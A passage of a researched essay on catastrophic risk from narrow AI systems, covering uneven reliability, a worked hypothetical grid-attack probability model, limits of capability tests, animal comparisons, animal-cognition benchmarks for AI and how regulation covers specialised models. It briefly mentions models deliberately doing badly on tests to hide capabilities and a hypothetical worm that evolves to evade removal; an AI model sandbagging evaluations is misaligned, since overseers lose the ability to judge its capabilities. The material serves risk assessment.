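Doubling the number of pylons shortens the gaps to 1 and 4 metres. The average gap is now 2.5 metres, or 3.4 as the walker experiences it, and the bridge is much safer for anyone who can tolerate gaps of 6 metres. But the walker still spends 80 per cent of the distance over the longer gaps. If people respond to the improvement by giving the system more critical work, for which the limit is 3 metres, the longer gaps again exceed the limit. This could happen if a control program performs well for years and people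 gradually give it more important jobs.

A user who could see where a system was reliable would use it for those tasks and avoid it for others, so even a poor system would be worth having. Warnings of low confidence could help in the same way. Users could also learn from experience, but Gans calculates that this would be slow when the tasks are varied and reliability changes sharply between them.

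Gans's model is mathematical, not a measurement of any real system. It assumes that tasks arrive evenly across the whole range, but people may bring mostly common problems, on which developers have concentrated their training. Users would then meet fewer gaps than Gans calculates. Emergencies, however, are rare and unusual, so they are likely to fall where the gaps are wide.

Knowing where a tool is reliable helps everyone who uses it, including attackers. Uneven reliability may not much hinder an attacker who can test the tool's suggestions and throw away the bad ones, but it would hinder an ordinary user who trusts every answer.

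### One attack, with and without a person

To predict harm from a profile, an assessor also has to know how abilities combine. Strength in one sometimes makes up for weakness in another, as when a forgetful person compensates by planning carefully. In other tasks, the weakest ability sets the limit. For example, someone with excellent spatial awareness still can't drive if they haven't learned to work the controls.

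A hypothetical attack on a regional power grid would require the ability to find flaws in the grid's control software, write messages that deceive its staff, and plan over several weeks.

| Ability | Level the attack demands | The system's level | A person's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Writing deceptive messages | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Planning | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The margin, m, is the level of an ability minus the level that the attack demands. A simplified version of the formula that Prunty and colleagues use turns it into a chance of success:

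Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m))

A margin of 0 gives a 50 per cent chance, a margin of 1 gives 73 per cent and a margin of −2 gives 12 per cent.

The system has margins of 1, 1 and −2. If its strengths can make up for its weakness, the average margin of 0 applies, and the attack has a 50 per cent chance of success. If its weakest ability sets the limit, the margin of −2 applies, and the chance is 12 per cent. When a person takes over the planning, all three margins become 1, and the chance is 73 per cent under either rule.

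| Who attacks | If strengths make up for weaknesses | If the weakest ability sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The system alone | 50% | 12% |
| The person alone | 34% | 5% |
| Both together | 73% | 73% |
| Both together, after the grid's owner fixes the most obvious flaws | 58% | 27% |

The weakest-ability rule seems more realistic for an attack of this kind, because better messages can't make a hopeless plan succeed. Under that rule, testers who studied the system by itself would estimate a 12 per cent chance of success, but the chance is six times as high when a competent planner uses the system. Because the difference comes from the user, the testers would also need a profile of the likely users.

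The last row shows the effect of a defence. Fixing the obvious flaws raises the level needed to find another from 4 to 6, which cuts the chance of success from 73 to 27 per cent with no change to the AI system.

A calculation like this covers only the harm that the attacker intends. If the system is poor at telling one network from another, it might also shut down a hospital that the attacker did not intend to harm. The attack itself is a competence hazard, but this additional harm would be an incompetence hazard and would need a separate estimate.

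The largest uncertainty is which rule real tasks follow. Prunty and colleagues used a rule between these two extremes, in which weak abilities count for more than strong ones but don't determine the result alone. They chose it by simulating 20 systems with known abilities and checking how well they could recover those abilities from test results. But the simulation and the analysis relied on the same assumptions, so the check cannot establish how abilities combine in office work, let alone in an attack.

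### What tests miss

A capability profile covers only the abilities that someone chose to test. The developers of a model for finding medicines have good reason to measure how well it predicts useful drugs, but may never think to measure how well it designs poisons. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) expect this problem to be worse for systems trained on unusual data. A language model also trained on genomes, for instance, might identify biological dangers that no expert had considered, so no expert would have thought to test for them.

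A failed test is also weak evidence that a system lacks an ability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that tests establish the minimum a system can do, not the maximum. In their best example, from computer security, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of a common type in one set of tests. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software. It exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt, more than 14 times the original rate, and all of them when it could try several times.

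Barnett and Thiergart think that tests can in principle rule out misuse of an existing system, but only if the testers are better than any attacker at drawing out its capabilities. That is very hard to guarantee for a model that anyone can download, as with many biological tools, because attackers can retrain it and have years to find a method the testers missed. The method need not be brilliant, since Barnett and Thiergart note that even systems below human level could make new kinds of attack possible by automating work that would otherwise need many people.

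Barnett and Thiergart also worry about models that deliberately do badly on tests to hide their capabilities, but a protein model lacks the awareness of testing that this would require.

New tools can also fill gaps that a profile records correctly. Prunty and colleagues tested AI models by themselves, but companies often connect them to memory, planning software and other programs. A simple monitor that records where everything is can largely make up for a model's inability to keep track of hidden objects, making the warehouse accident less likely. Similarly, planning software could replace the human planner in the power grid attack, and a profile of the original system would not show this change.

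An accurate capability profile can become out of date when a system is used in a new place, even if the system itself has not changed. A program that controls a dam may pass every test on a river with gentle floods and fail on one where the water rises twice as fast. Its owner might not consider this a new use, since the program does the same job on both rivers. A safety rule that required new tests only when developers changed the software would not cover this case.

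## What animals and other organisms show

Animals have uneven abilities too. A homing pigeon can find its way home from hundreds of kilometres away, which few people could do without a map, but it cannot read a road sign. Some researchers compare AI with animals to learn whether something less intelligent than people can endanger them. Others want to use the methods of animal psychology to find out what an AI system can really do.

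### The gorilla comparison

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the comparison between people and gorillas the "gorilla problem". If humans gained power over gorillas by being more intelligent, machines more intelligent than humans might gain similar power over people.

This argument is about superhuman machines. It does not imply that less intelligent machines are safe, just as the fact that lions are dangerous does not imply that everything else is harmless.

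Intelligence is also only part of the explanation for human power. An unarmed person would lose a fight with a gorilla, but people as a group have the advantage because they cooperate in large numbers, use tools that earlier generations invented, and outnumber gorillas by more than 20,000 to one. Gorillas suffered because people wanted meat, timber, minerals and farmland, though few people ever wanted to dominate them. The Ebola virus, which has no intelligence, is also one of the gravest threats to gorillas. In the early 2000s, it killed about 5,000 of them in one part of the Republic of the Congo.

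### Whether intelligence brings a drive to dominate

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they write that intelligence is a means of reaching goals but does not supply them. Animals want to survive because natural selection favoured those that did. AI systems have not gone through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to develop a survival instinct or a wish to rule.

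Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, citing other intelligent animals as evidence. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them.

Elephants show that an intelligent animal need not be domineering. But the decline of gorillas shows that a species can do great harm to another without wanting to dominate it. A machine might likewise seek money or computing power because they were useful for its goal, as the argument from instrumental convergence implies.

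The engineer Minai (2025) also draws on animals in *Bounded Alignment* but reaches the opposite conclusion. Minai argues that an agent needs drives of its own, such as curiosity and self-preservation, to cope with a complex and dangerous world. Self-preservation would then lead to other drives, including caution and a tendency to seek dominance. On this view, even a robot waiter would need such drives to be useful, and people should expect it to behave only about as well as a decent person or a trained animal.

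Evidence from animals cannot settle this disagreement. Every intelligent animal evolved by natural selection, so its drives might come from its intelligence or from the way it evolved.

Neither side gives much reason to think simple systems are safe. Minai's argument is about agents with general intelligence, so it doesn't apply to a protein model. If Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't make a machine seek power, making it less intelligent won't prevent it from doing so. They worry more about weapons, economic disruption and failures in life-critical applications than about a robot takeover, and narrow AI can be involved in all three.

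### A virus and a toad

The virus that causes COVID-19 has no brain, and its genome is about 30,000 letters long, which would fit in a file of about 7.5 kilobytes. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic led to 14.9 million more deaths than expected in 2020 and 2021, including some from disrupted health care. That is above Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths for a catastrophic risk.

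The virus did so much damage because it reproduced quickly in a population with almost no immunity to it. A simple model shows how much the immunity matters:

R = R₀ × s

New infections in round n = starting infections × Rⁿ

R₀ is the number of people one infected person would infect if nobody were immune. R, the number when some people are immune, is R₀ times s, the share of people who are not immune. Suppose R₀ is 2.5, roughly its value early in the pandemic. If nobody is immune and nothing slows the virus, a single infection leads to about 91 million new ones in the twentieth round. If 70 per cent of people are immune to the same virus, R falls to 0.75, and 1,000 infections lead to only about three new ones in the twentieth round.

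Cane toads are a little more intelligent than viruses, but their intelligence is too limited to explain their success. In 1935, sugar growers in Queensland, Australia, imported about 100 toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles that were damaging their crops. The toads did little to control the beetles. However, a female can lay thousands of eggs at a time, and Australia now has an estimated 200 million toads or more. Native predators had no resistance to the toads' poison, so many died after eating them. As the toads spread, those at the front of the invasion evolved longer legs and travelled faster.

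Swarms do harm through their numbers. A square kilometre of desert locusts may contain 40 million insects, each of which eats about two grams of plants a day. Together they eat 80 tonnes a day, about as much as 35,000 people.

Parasites can depend on other creatures to spread and reproduce. The single-celled malaria parasite travels from person to person in mosquitoes and kills roughly 600,000 people a year. Another parasite, *Toxoplasma*, breeds in cats and can make infected rodents less afraid of them. It understands neither animal, but parasites that happened to have this effect probably left more offspring. A recommendation program may similarly become very good at holding people's attention without understanding why they watch, because its training rewards whatever keeps them watching.

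### Which AI systems are similar

Most narrow AI lacks the features that make viruses and invasive species so hard to stop.

| | Copies itself | Changes without human help | What its numbers depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 virus | Yes | Yes | People it can infect |
| Cane toad | Yes | Yes | Food and a lack of effective predators |
| Protein-design tool | No | No | People who download it |
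| Driving software | No | No | The company that installs it |
| Killer drone | No | No | Factories |
| Slammer worm | Yes | No | Computers with one particular flaw |
| Adaptive worm (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Computers with many different flaws |

The comparison with a virus applies to what a protein-design tool might help make, not to the tool itself. The tool stays on the computers where people put it and does not change on its own. But someone could use it to help design a pathogen, which would reproduce and evolve.

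Drone swarms resemble locust swarms in their numbers, but locusts feed themselves and reproduce, while people have to build, charge and transport every drone. A government could therefore stop a drone swarm from growing by closing the factory that makes the drones.

Computer worms are the closest match. Slammer had a supply of undefended hosts and spread much faster than any virus that infects people. But its copies were identical, so one patch protected a machine against all of them. An adaptive worm of the kind Turchin and Denkenberger imagine would be more like influenza, which changes so often that people need new vaccines. It would also be an exception to Zador and LeCun's point about natural selection, because the versions best at spreading and avoiding removal would become the most common without anyone having to give the worm a survival instinct.

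Driving software is more like a crop than a disease. In the 1840s, many poor families in Ireland lived mainly on one variety of potato, the Lumper. Farmers grew new plants from pieces of old ones, so the plants were nearly identical, and a blight that could kill one could kill almost all of them. About a million people died in the famine that followed. The potatoes contributed to the disaster without spreading or attacking anyone, because they shared a weakness and people depended on them. A fleet of identical cars might be dangerous for the same reason.

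The blight only partly explains the famine, since families with other food or the money to buy it were much less likely to starve. The British government's relief was also badly inadequate. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's terms, the microbe was the hazard, and exposure and vulnerability turned it into a catastrophe.

### What the examples say about probability

One pandemic shows that something less intelligent than people can be dangerous, but not how likely a simple AI system is to cause a catastrophe. People remember the COVID-19 virus and the cane toad because they did so much harm, but most viruses never infect a person, and most species that people carry abroad never become pests.

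Ecologists have tried to estimate how often introduced species cause trouble. By an old rule of thumb, about one in ten species introduced to a new region establishes itself there, and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, which makes about one introduction in a hundred harmful. For vertebrates, some studies have found rates closer to a half at each stage, or one in four overall. So even with thousands of cases to count, the estimate depends heavily on which species are included. Nobody has a comparable count for narrow AI systems, and the rates for introduced species can't be applied to them.

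Biologists have linked a fungal skin disease to the presumed extinction of about 90 amphibian species, although some researchers dispute part of that total. A mindless organism can apparently wipe out a species. But many of those amphibians lived in small areas, whereas humans live almost everywhere and can isolate themselves, develop vaccines and change their behaviour. These extinctions are a reason not to rule out human extinction from a simple cause, but they are a poor guide to how likely it is.

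### How psychologists test clever animals

Animal psychologists have spent more than a century trying not to overestimate their subjects. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof, and a commission of experts appeared to confirm it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the simple test that exposed the mistake. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, which would have made no difference if Hans had been doing arithmetic. Hans was reacting to slight, unconscious movements that people made when he reached the right number.

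A computer program has made a similar mistake with pictures of horses. It recognised them almost perfectly, but only because many of the photographs contained the same copyright tag, and nobody could have detected this from its score alone.

*Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) cites the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's rule that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental ability if a lower one can explain its behavior. The paper also cites a warning from the primatologist Frans de Waal that a lack of evidence for an ability is not evidence that the animal lacks it.

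Attempts to teach language to apes show how researchers can overestimate an animal's abilities when they neglect simpler explanations. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) recounts how a chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Washoe seemed to have invented a new phrase, but she might have been naming the water and then the bird. Researchers collected impressive examples like this without checking how often such combinations occurred by chance.

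Another psychologist, Herbert Terrace, hoped to prove that a chimpanzee called Nim could use language. He recorded every session and counted the signs. The recordings showed that Nim's trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and was little more than repeated requests for an orange. The simpler explanation was that Nim kept signing until food arrived. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, want AI researchers to rely less on striking anecdotes, include control conditions and say in advance what would count against their theory.

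The opposite mistake is to give an animal a test that it fails for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give the example of object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. In early experiments, researchers hid a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen and left the reward there. Dogs often failed to find it, so they seemed to lack the ability. Later work showed that the moving container had distracted them, and they did better on other tests.

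Voudouris and colleagues call for a comparative science of AI that guards against both errors. They think researchers should rule out other explanations for a success and consider whether a failure reflects the way a system takes in information. Language models, for example, have struggled to add large numbers partly because they receive digits in groups, and they do much better when researchers reduce that problem. Image-recognition programs, on the other hand, can seem to see as people do, but their accuracy can collapse when someone changes a picture too slightly for a person to notice.

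*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) makes a related recommendation to distinguish performance, which is what a system does in a particular test, from competence, which is what it is able to do. It also stresses the value of negative results, which researchers may be tempted to leave unpublished.

These methods are useful for specialised systems as well as chatbots. Suppose a program that checks orders for dangerous DNA is right 98 per cent of the time, but all the dangerous examples came from one database, which adds the same line of text to every file. A tester could remove that line from the dangerous files and add it to harmless ones. If the program then approved the dangerous orders, the tester would know it had learned to recognise the line and not the DNA.

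### The Animal-AI tests

Some researchers have turned animal experiments into tests for AI. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulated arena in which an agent, shown as a ball, searches for food before time runs out. The agent sees through a camera and can move forwards or backwards and turn. Green and yellow balls are food, while touching a red ball or a red patch of floor ends the attempt. The arena can also contain walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes.

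Beyret and colleagues followed three rules from animal research. The animal must already have the basic skills and motivation needed for the test, such as being able to move around and wanting food. Success must require the ability under study. The researcher must remove or control for anything else that could explain success, such as a smell that leads to the food.

A small maze experiment showed why familiar tests can be misleading. The researchers trained one agent on many mazes with a two-by-two layout and another in arenas with randomly placed walls, then tested both on four kinds of maze.

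| Training | Two-by-two | Three-by-three | Scrambled | Circular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two mazes | 99% | 78% | 55% | 41% |
| Randomly placed walls | 64% | 70% | 53% | 39% |

The maze specialist scored 99 per cent on the kind of maze it knew but did hardly better than the other agent on a circular one. Anyone who saw only the first result would have thought it was good at mazes in general.

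The organisers of a 2019 competition created 300 tests in ten categories and kept them secret so that developers could not train their agents on them. Microscopic worms can pass some of the easiest tests, while only animals such as crows and chimpanzees pass the hardest. Halfway through the competition, the best agents scored around 40 per cent.

*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 of the agents with 52 children aged 6 to 10 on 40 of the tests. On average, the children earned 61 per cent of the available points and the agents earned 34 per cent. The last column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen agent would outscore a randomly chosen child, counting a tie as half a win. If the two groups were equal, this would be 50 per cent.

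| Category | What the agent has to do | Chance of outscoring a child |
|---|---|---|
| Food retrieval | Reach food in an open arena | 35% |
| Preferences | Choose the better reward | 43% |
| Obstacles | Get around walls and ramps | 3% |
| Avoidance | Keep away from harmful areas | 17% |
| Spatial reasoning | Work out where unseen food must be | 13% |
| Generalisation | Ignore changes such as new wall colours | 10% |
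| Internal models | Keep going when the lights go out | 19% |
| Object permanence | Remember food that has gone out of sight | 5% |
| Numbers | Choose between groups of rewards | 14% |
| Causal reasoning | Use objects as tools | 25% |

The differences in the first two categories were small enough to be due to chance, but the children were clearly better in the other eight. Both groups did badly at using tools.

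Some agents appeared to rely on shortcuts. The competition's winner, Trrrrr, could solve a Y-shaped maze when the food was inside the Y and the agent outside, but not when they changed places. Such changes affected the children's performance much less. Trrrrr and the runner-up, ironbar, had nearly identical total scores but very different strengths. At simple food retrieval, ironbar did better than 97 per cent of the children, while Trrrrr was about average.

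The comparison was not entirely fair to either group. The children had twice as long for each test because they needed more time to see and react, but they had to use a keyboard. Those who often played video games with a joystick tended to do better. Age made no clear difference, which is surprising because the abilities tested develop during childhood. The scores may therefore reflect skill at video games as well as understanding of the physical world. The average child fell short of the pass mark, although Beyret and colleagues had reported that people scored close to 100 per cent, which suggests that human ability is easy to exaggerate when nobody tests it.

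### What later systems have done

Newer learning methods did not always do better. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, a paper on an updated version of the arena, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2025) worked out where several agents would have placed among 64 competitors. Dreamer-v3, an advanced system that learns a model of its surroundings, would have come 25th. A program that followed a few handwritten rules would have come 27th, and one that moved at random 60th. An agent trained with the standard method PPO would have come 61st, even though it had practised on versions of the test tasks. The competition's top two agents also used forms of PPO, but their developers had customised them and designed their own training, so the name of a learning method is evidently a poor guide to what a system can do.

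Language models also struggled at first. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) tested three leading models of the time on the same 40 tasks as the children. The models passed some of the simplest tests, but the children did better at every level. The test may have underestimated the models, as the early experiments did with dogs. A model had to write a series of movements and saw a new picture only after completing them, so it could turn past the food without noticing it. It could also write no more than 30 of these instructions in each test. *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* likewise found that leading models performed close to chance on several classic animal experiments.

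By 2026, the best models were beating estimates of what rodents can do. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) turned nine rodent experiments into mazes and chambers drawn with text characters. The models were not told the goal and had to discover it from rewards. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with a reference figure of 78.9 per cent for rodents. It also solved every trial of a maze that requires remembering which arms it has visited. Rodents manage about 70 per cent on that task, and the best of the smaller, downloadable models managed 10 per cent.

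These figures do not show that the model is better than a rat at what rats do. Bugaud estimated the rodent scores from published experiments with different procedures, and rats have not been tested on text mazes. In one of the original experiments, a rodent swims in a pool until it finds a platform hidden under the water, and then has to remember where the platform was. In the text version, the platform appears on the map as a symbol. A route-finding program with no memory of the pool always succeeded by heading for any goal symbol it could see, which is the kind of simpler explanation that Pfungst looked for.

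The oddest results came from a very narrow program that used a table to record which action had brought the most reward in each situation. It succeeded 98 per cent of the time at pressing a lever for food and always learned to escape an unpleasant stimulus, which rats avoid about 70 per cent of the time. But it failed every spatial maze, and its average of 31.2 per cent was below the 38 per cent for random moves. A simple program can therefore outperform an animal on one standard test of learning and fail another.

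The way people connect a model to its task can matter as much as the model. One small model's score in Bugaud's tests ranged from 20 to 57 per cent depending on settings such as how many moves it had to plan at once. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect with robots. The best language model completed only 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove, when it had to direct a simulated robot arm's movements itself. The models did much better when they supervised a separate program that had already learned to move the arm.

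### Why a clever animal is not necessarily a dangerous one

Tests designed for animals can reveal weaknesses in AI systems that matter for safety. A test of object permanence could expose the weakness behind the imagined forklift accident before anyone used the system. Carefully chosen variations could also show whether a driving system recognises a closed road or only the orange cones that usually mark one.

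But these tests measure ability, which is often a poor guide to harm. Mosquitoes kill more people than any other animal because they carry diseases such as malaria, and a rat that fails every memory test can still carry plague. Estimating the danger requires knowing what diseases the animal carries, how many such animals there are and how well people can protect themselves.

The same is true of software. Slammer, which could not see or move, would have failed all 300 Animal-AI tests, and a protein-design tool could not attempt them. Dreamer-v3 would have beaten most of the competition's agents, but it is harmless in an arena where it can only look for food.

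## Whether risk assessment leaves narrow systems out

International reviews, AI companies' safety policies and the newest AI laws concentrate on general-purpose models, and several of them deliberately exclude narrow systems. However, regulators of aircraft, medicine and finance were examining narrow software long before chatbots had safety policies. Turchin and Denkenberger's complaint about "orphaned" risks therefore applies to a few narrow systems but not to many others.

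### The international reviews

The International AI Safety Reports, the closest thing to an official survey of AI risk, cover general-purpose AI. They discuss narrow systems mainly as supporting evidence.

The reports' scope is wider than it sounds, because they count AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2 as general-purpose, and the 2026 edition discusses the lack of safeguards on biological tools. Trading programs, missile guidance and the software that runs a dam do not qualify as general-purpose. The reports therefore cover the specialised systems that most worry biosecurity experts, but they are much less useful to someone worried about ordinary failures of simple software.

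A review can't cover every system, and leaving out trading software does no harm if financial regulators are studying it. But readers who go by the title may mistake the reports for a survey of all the risks of AI.

More general systems also lack careful assessment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that writers mostly describe the risk of human extinction from AI vaguely, and seldom set out the steps that would lead from existing systems to a catastrophe.

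### What AI companies test for

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks from their AI. The agreement applied only to "frontier AI", which it defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, so it did not cover specialised tools.

The resulting policies name particular abilities that would require stronger protections. These are the main ones that three companies tracked in 2025:

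| Company | Abilities |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Helping to make biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, improving AI |
| Anthropic | Helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, AI research |
| Google DeepMind | The same four kinds of weapon, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research |

All three of Sotala's crucial capabilities are in the table, so these companies evidently accept that a single ability can be dangerous enough to need special treatment. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Anthropic did not have to decide whether the model was close to human-level general intelligence to do this.

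But the companies test for dangerous capabilities. A model too weak to help with a weapon passes these tests easily, and the policies offer little guidance to a water company considering using the same model to control a reservoir.

The policies also bind only the companies that wrote them, whereas many biological tools come from universities. Some developers of specialised tools assess or reduce the risks voluntarily. Google DeepMind consulted more than 50 outside experts, including biosecurity specialists, before it released AlphaFold 3, and Evo 2's developers left data on viruses that infect humans out of its training set. A less careful laboratory could have skipped both steps without breaking any commitment.

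### Europe's two sets of rules

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for risky uses of AI. The rules for general-purpose models don't apply to most narrow systems, but the rules for risky uses cover many of them.

Developers of a general-purpose model face the strictest duties if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models that it considers equally capable. The developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

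All of this applies only to general-purpose models. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. A model that only plays chess or forecasts the weather does not count, even if its training took more calculations than that.

A rule of thumb shows where a large biological model would stand:

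Training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data

The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA. Its training therefore took roughly 6 × 40 billion × 9 trillion, or 2.2 × 10²⁴, calculations, which is about a fifth of the European threshold for systemic risk. A version ten times larger would exceed the threshold, but these duties would probably still not apply to it. Because it generates genomes rather than language, it probably would not count as general-purpose under European law, although the international reports class Evo 2 as general-purpose.

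The second set of rules does not depend on computation. It covers AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control, and AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic or the supply of water, gas and electricity. It also covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and many medical devices. Suppliers must manage the risks, keep records, allow for human supervision and show that the system is accurate and robust.

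The Act is concerned with what a program does where it is used, which is close to what Dobbe and other safety engineers would ask for. A program that controlled the gates of a hydroelectric dam could count as high-risk even if somebody had trained it on a laptop.

The list has gaps, some of them deliberate. The Act does not apply to military systems or to AI developed and used solely for scientific research. It also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Knight Capital's Power Peg and Boeing's MCAS would not have counted as AI. The high-risk uses do not include share trading or protein design.

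European negotiators also agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules to 2027, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. The duties for general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025, so Europe started with the systems that were attracting the most attention.

### American thresholds

For a little over a year, the United States had a reporting rule specifically for biological models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including how they protected the model and what their safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

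| Rule | Models it applied to | Training calculations |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | General-purpose | 10²⁵ |
| US order of 2023, general threshold | Any | 10²⁶ |
| US order of 2023, biological threshold | Trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ |

The lower figure shows that officials had considered specialised systems and recognised that a model of genomes could become dangerous with far less computation than a chatbot. By the estimate above, Evo 2's training computation was about 22 times the biological threshold.

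President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Evo 2 came out the following month. The revocation removed only a limited safeguard, because the order required companies to report but gave officials no power to stop a release. Even its low threshold would have missed many biological tools, which need only modest computing power.

State law has not filled the gap. A 2025 California law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes. It counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, a far lower threshold than most writers use. But the law covers only broad models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so the developer of a narrow system has no duties under it, even if the system could cause harm on that scale.

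Members of Congress put forward three major proposals in 2026, none of which has become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and another would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. All three concern frontier AI, so they would probably not cover a small protein-design tool unless Congress added something like the old biological threshold.

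### Why small models escape

Thresholds based on computation also miss small chatbots, which can do many kinds of tasks but are much weaker than the leading models. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examined models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which can run on consumer hardware.

By the rule of thumb, a model with 30 billion parameters would have to learn from about 56 trillion pieces of text to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. Qwen3, a heavily trained family of open models from 2025, learned from about 36 trillion.

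Small models have also been improving quickly. Puri, a researcher at RAND, collected test results for more than 5,000 open language models and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. The size needed to average 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. That was a respectable score, since the best model averaged 52 per cent. A fixed threshold therefore lets through increasingly capable models each year. Puri acknowledges that some of the improvement may be illusory, because developers can train models to do well on well-known tests.

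Puri then estimated how much computing power a criminal or propagandist would need, in four steps:

1. Find a real campaign of fraud, extortion or disinformation, so that the scale is realistic. One example was a network of automated accounts that posted 50,000 to 100,000 messages around the Brexit referendum.
2. Break the campaign into the text, images and speech that an AI model would have to produce.
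3. Measure how much work each item takes on an ordinary data-centre chip.
4. Repeat the calculation many times with different assumptions, such as longer messages or sharper pictures.

Ten older chips, which together cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for any of the campaigns, even at the upper end of the estimates. A single recent desktop computer could handle many of the campaigns.

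Puri found that lowering the thresholds would restrict legitimate uses before harmful ones. He made the same measurements for five legitimate uses, including predicting protein structures, filtering spam and recognising objects for self-driving cars, and all five needed more computation than any of the harmful campaigns. One typical biomedical experiment used enough computation to generate hundreds of millions of fake messages or images.

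The study examined whether the campaigns were affordable but did not test whether they would work. Puri cites experiments by others that make success plausible. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters was as politically persuasive as many larger ones. In another, people could identify fake faces made by a small model only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Even successful campaigns of this kind would fall well short of a global catastrophe. Puri quotes an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost to one type of email fraud in 2023, for example. He suggests that designing a deadly pathogen might also need very little computation, but his simulations do not cover that. He accepts that limits on computing power would still help against threats that grow with scale, such as drone swarms and mass surveillance.

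Puri therefore gives strong evidence that the rules are weak, but little evidence about catastrophe. He would prefer to test what models can do, whatever their size, and to protect the other things an attacker would need, such as access to a laboratory.

### Incompetence as a category of risk

Catalogues of AI risks include incompetence. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and sorted most of them into 24 types. One type, "lack of capability or robustness", covers harm from systems that fail to work reliably, especially in critical applications. It belongs to a group on the safety and limitations of AI systems, which also includes "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception, hacking or developing weapons. More than three-quarters of the lists included something from that group.

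The repository sorts risks by their causes and effects, so it has no separate category for narrow systems and does not need one. A protein-design tool could come under dangerous capabilities or weapons development, and an unreliable driving program under lack of capability. The flash crash would fit best under "multi-agent risks", which include failures that spread from one system to another. Only 7 per cent of the lists mentioned multi-agent risks, although such a failure had caused one of the best-known accidents with automated software more than a decade earlier. This is better evidence of neglect than anything about narrow systems as a whole.

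Counting entries in the repository would underestimate how much work exists on narrow systems, because of how Slattery and colleagues chose their sources. They left out lists that dealt with a single industry or a very specific AI tool, and they advise people with a specialised interest, such as medical diagnosis, to use a specialised list. Of the 74 lists they kept, 31 were explicitly about language models, generative AI or general-purpose AI, and another 27 did not define what kind of AI they meant.

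Several of the same researchers then asked experts how serious the 24 types of risk were. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. It ran three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 participants from 37 countries.

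For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would take no new precautions, and once assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective ones.

| | Dangerous capabilities | Lack of capability or robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity without new precautions (1 to 5) | 3.49 | No more than 3.44 |
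| Chance of catastrophe with practical precautions | 12% | 5% to 10% |
| Participants who claimed expertise | 120 | 127 |

Dangerous capabilities tied with competitive pressure and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity. Lack of capability was outside the top five. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 21.5 per cent if no new precautions are taken.

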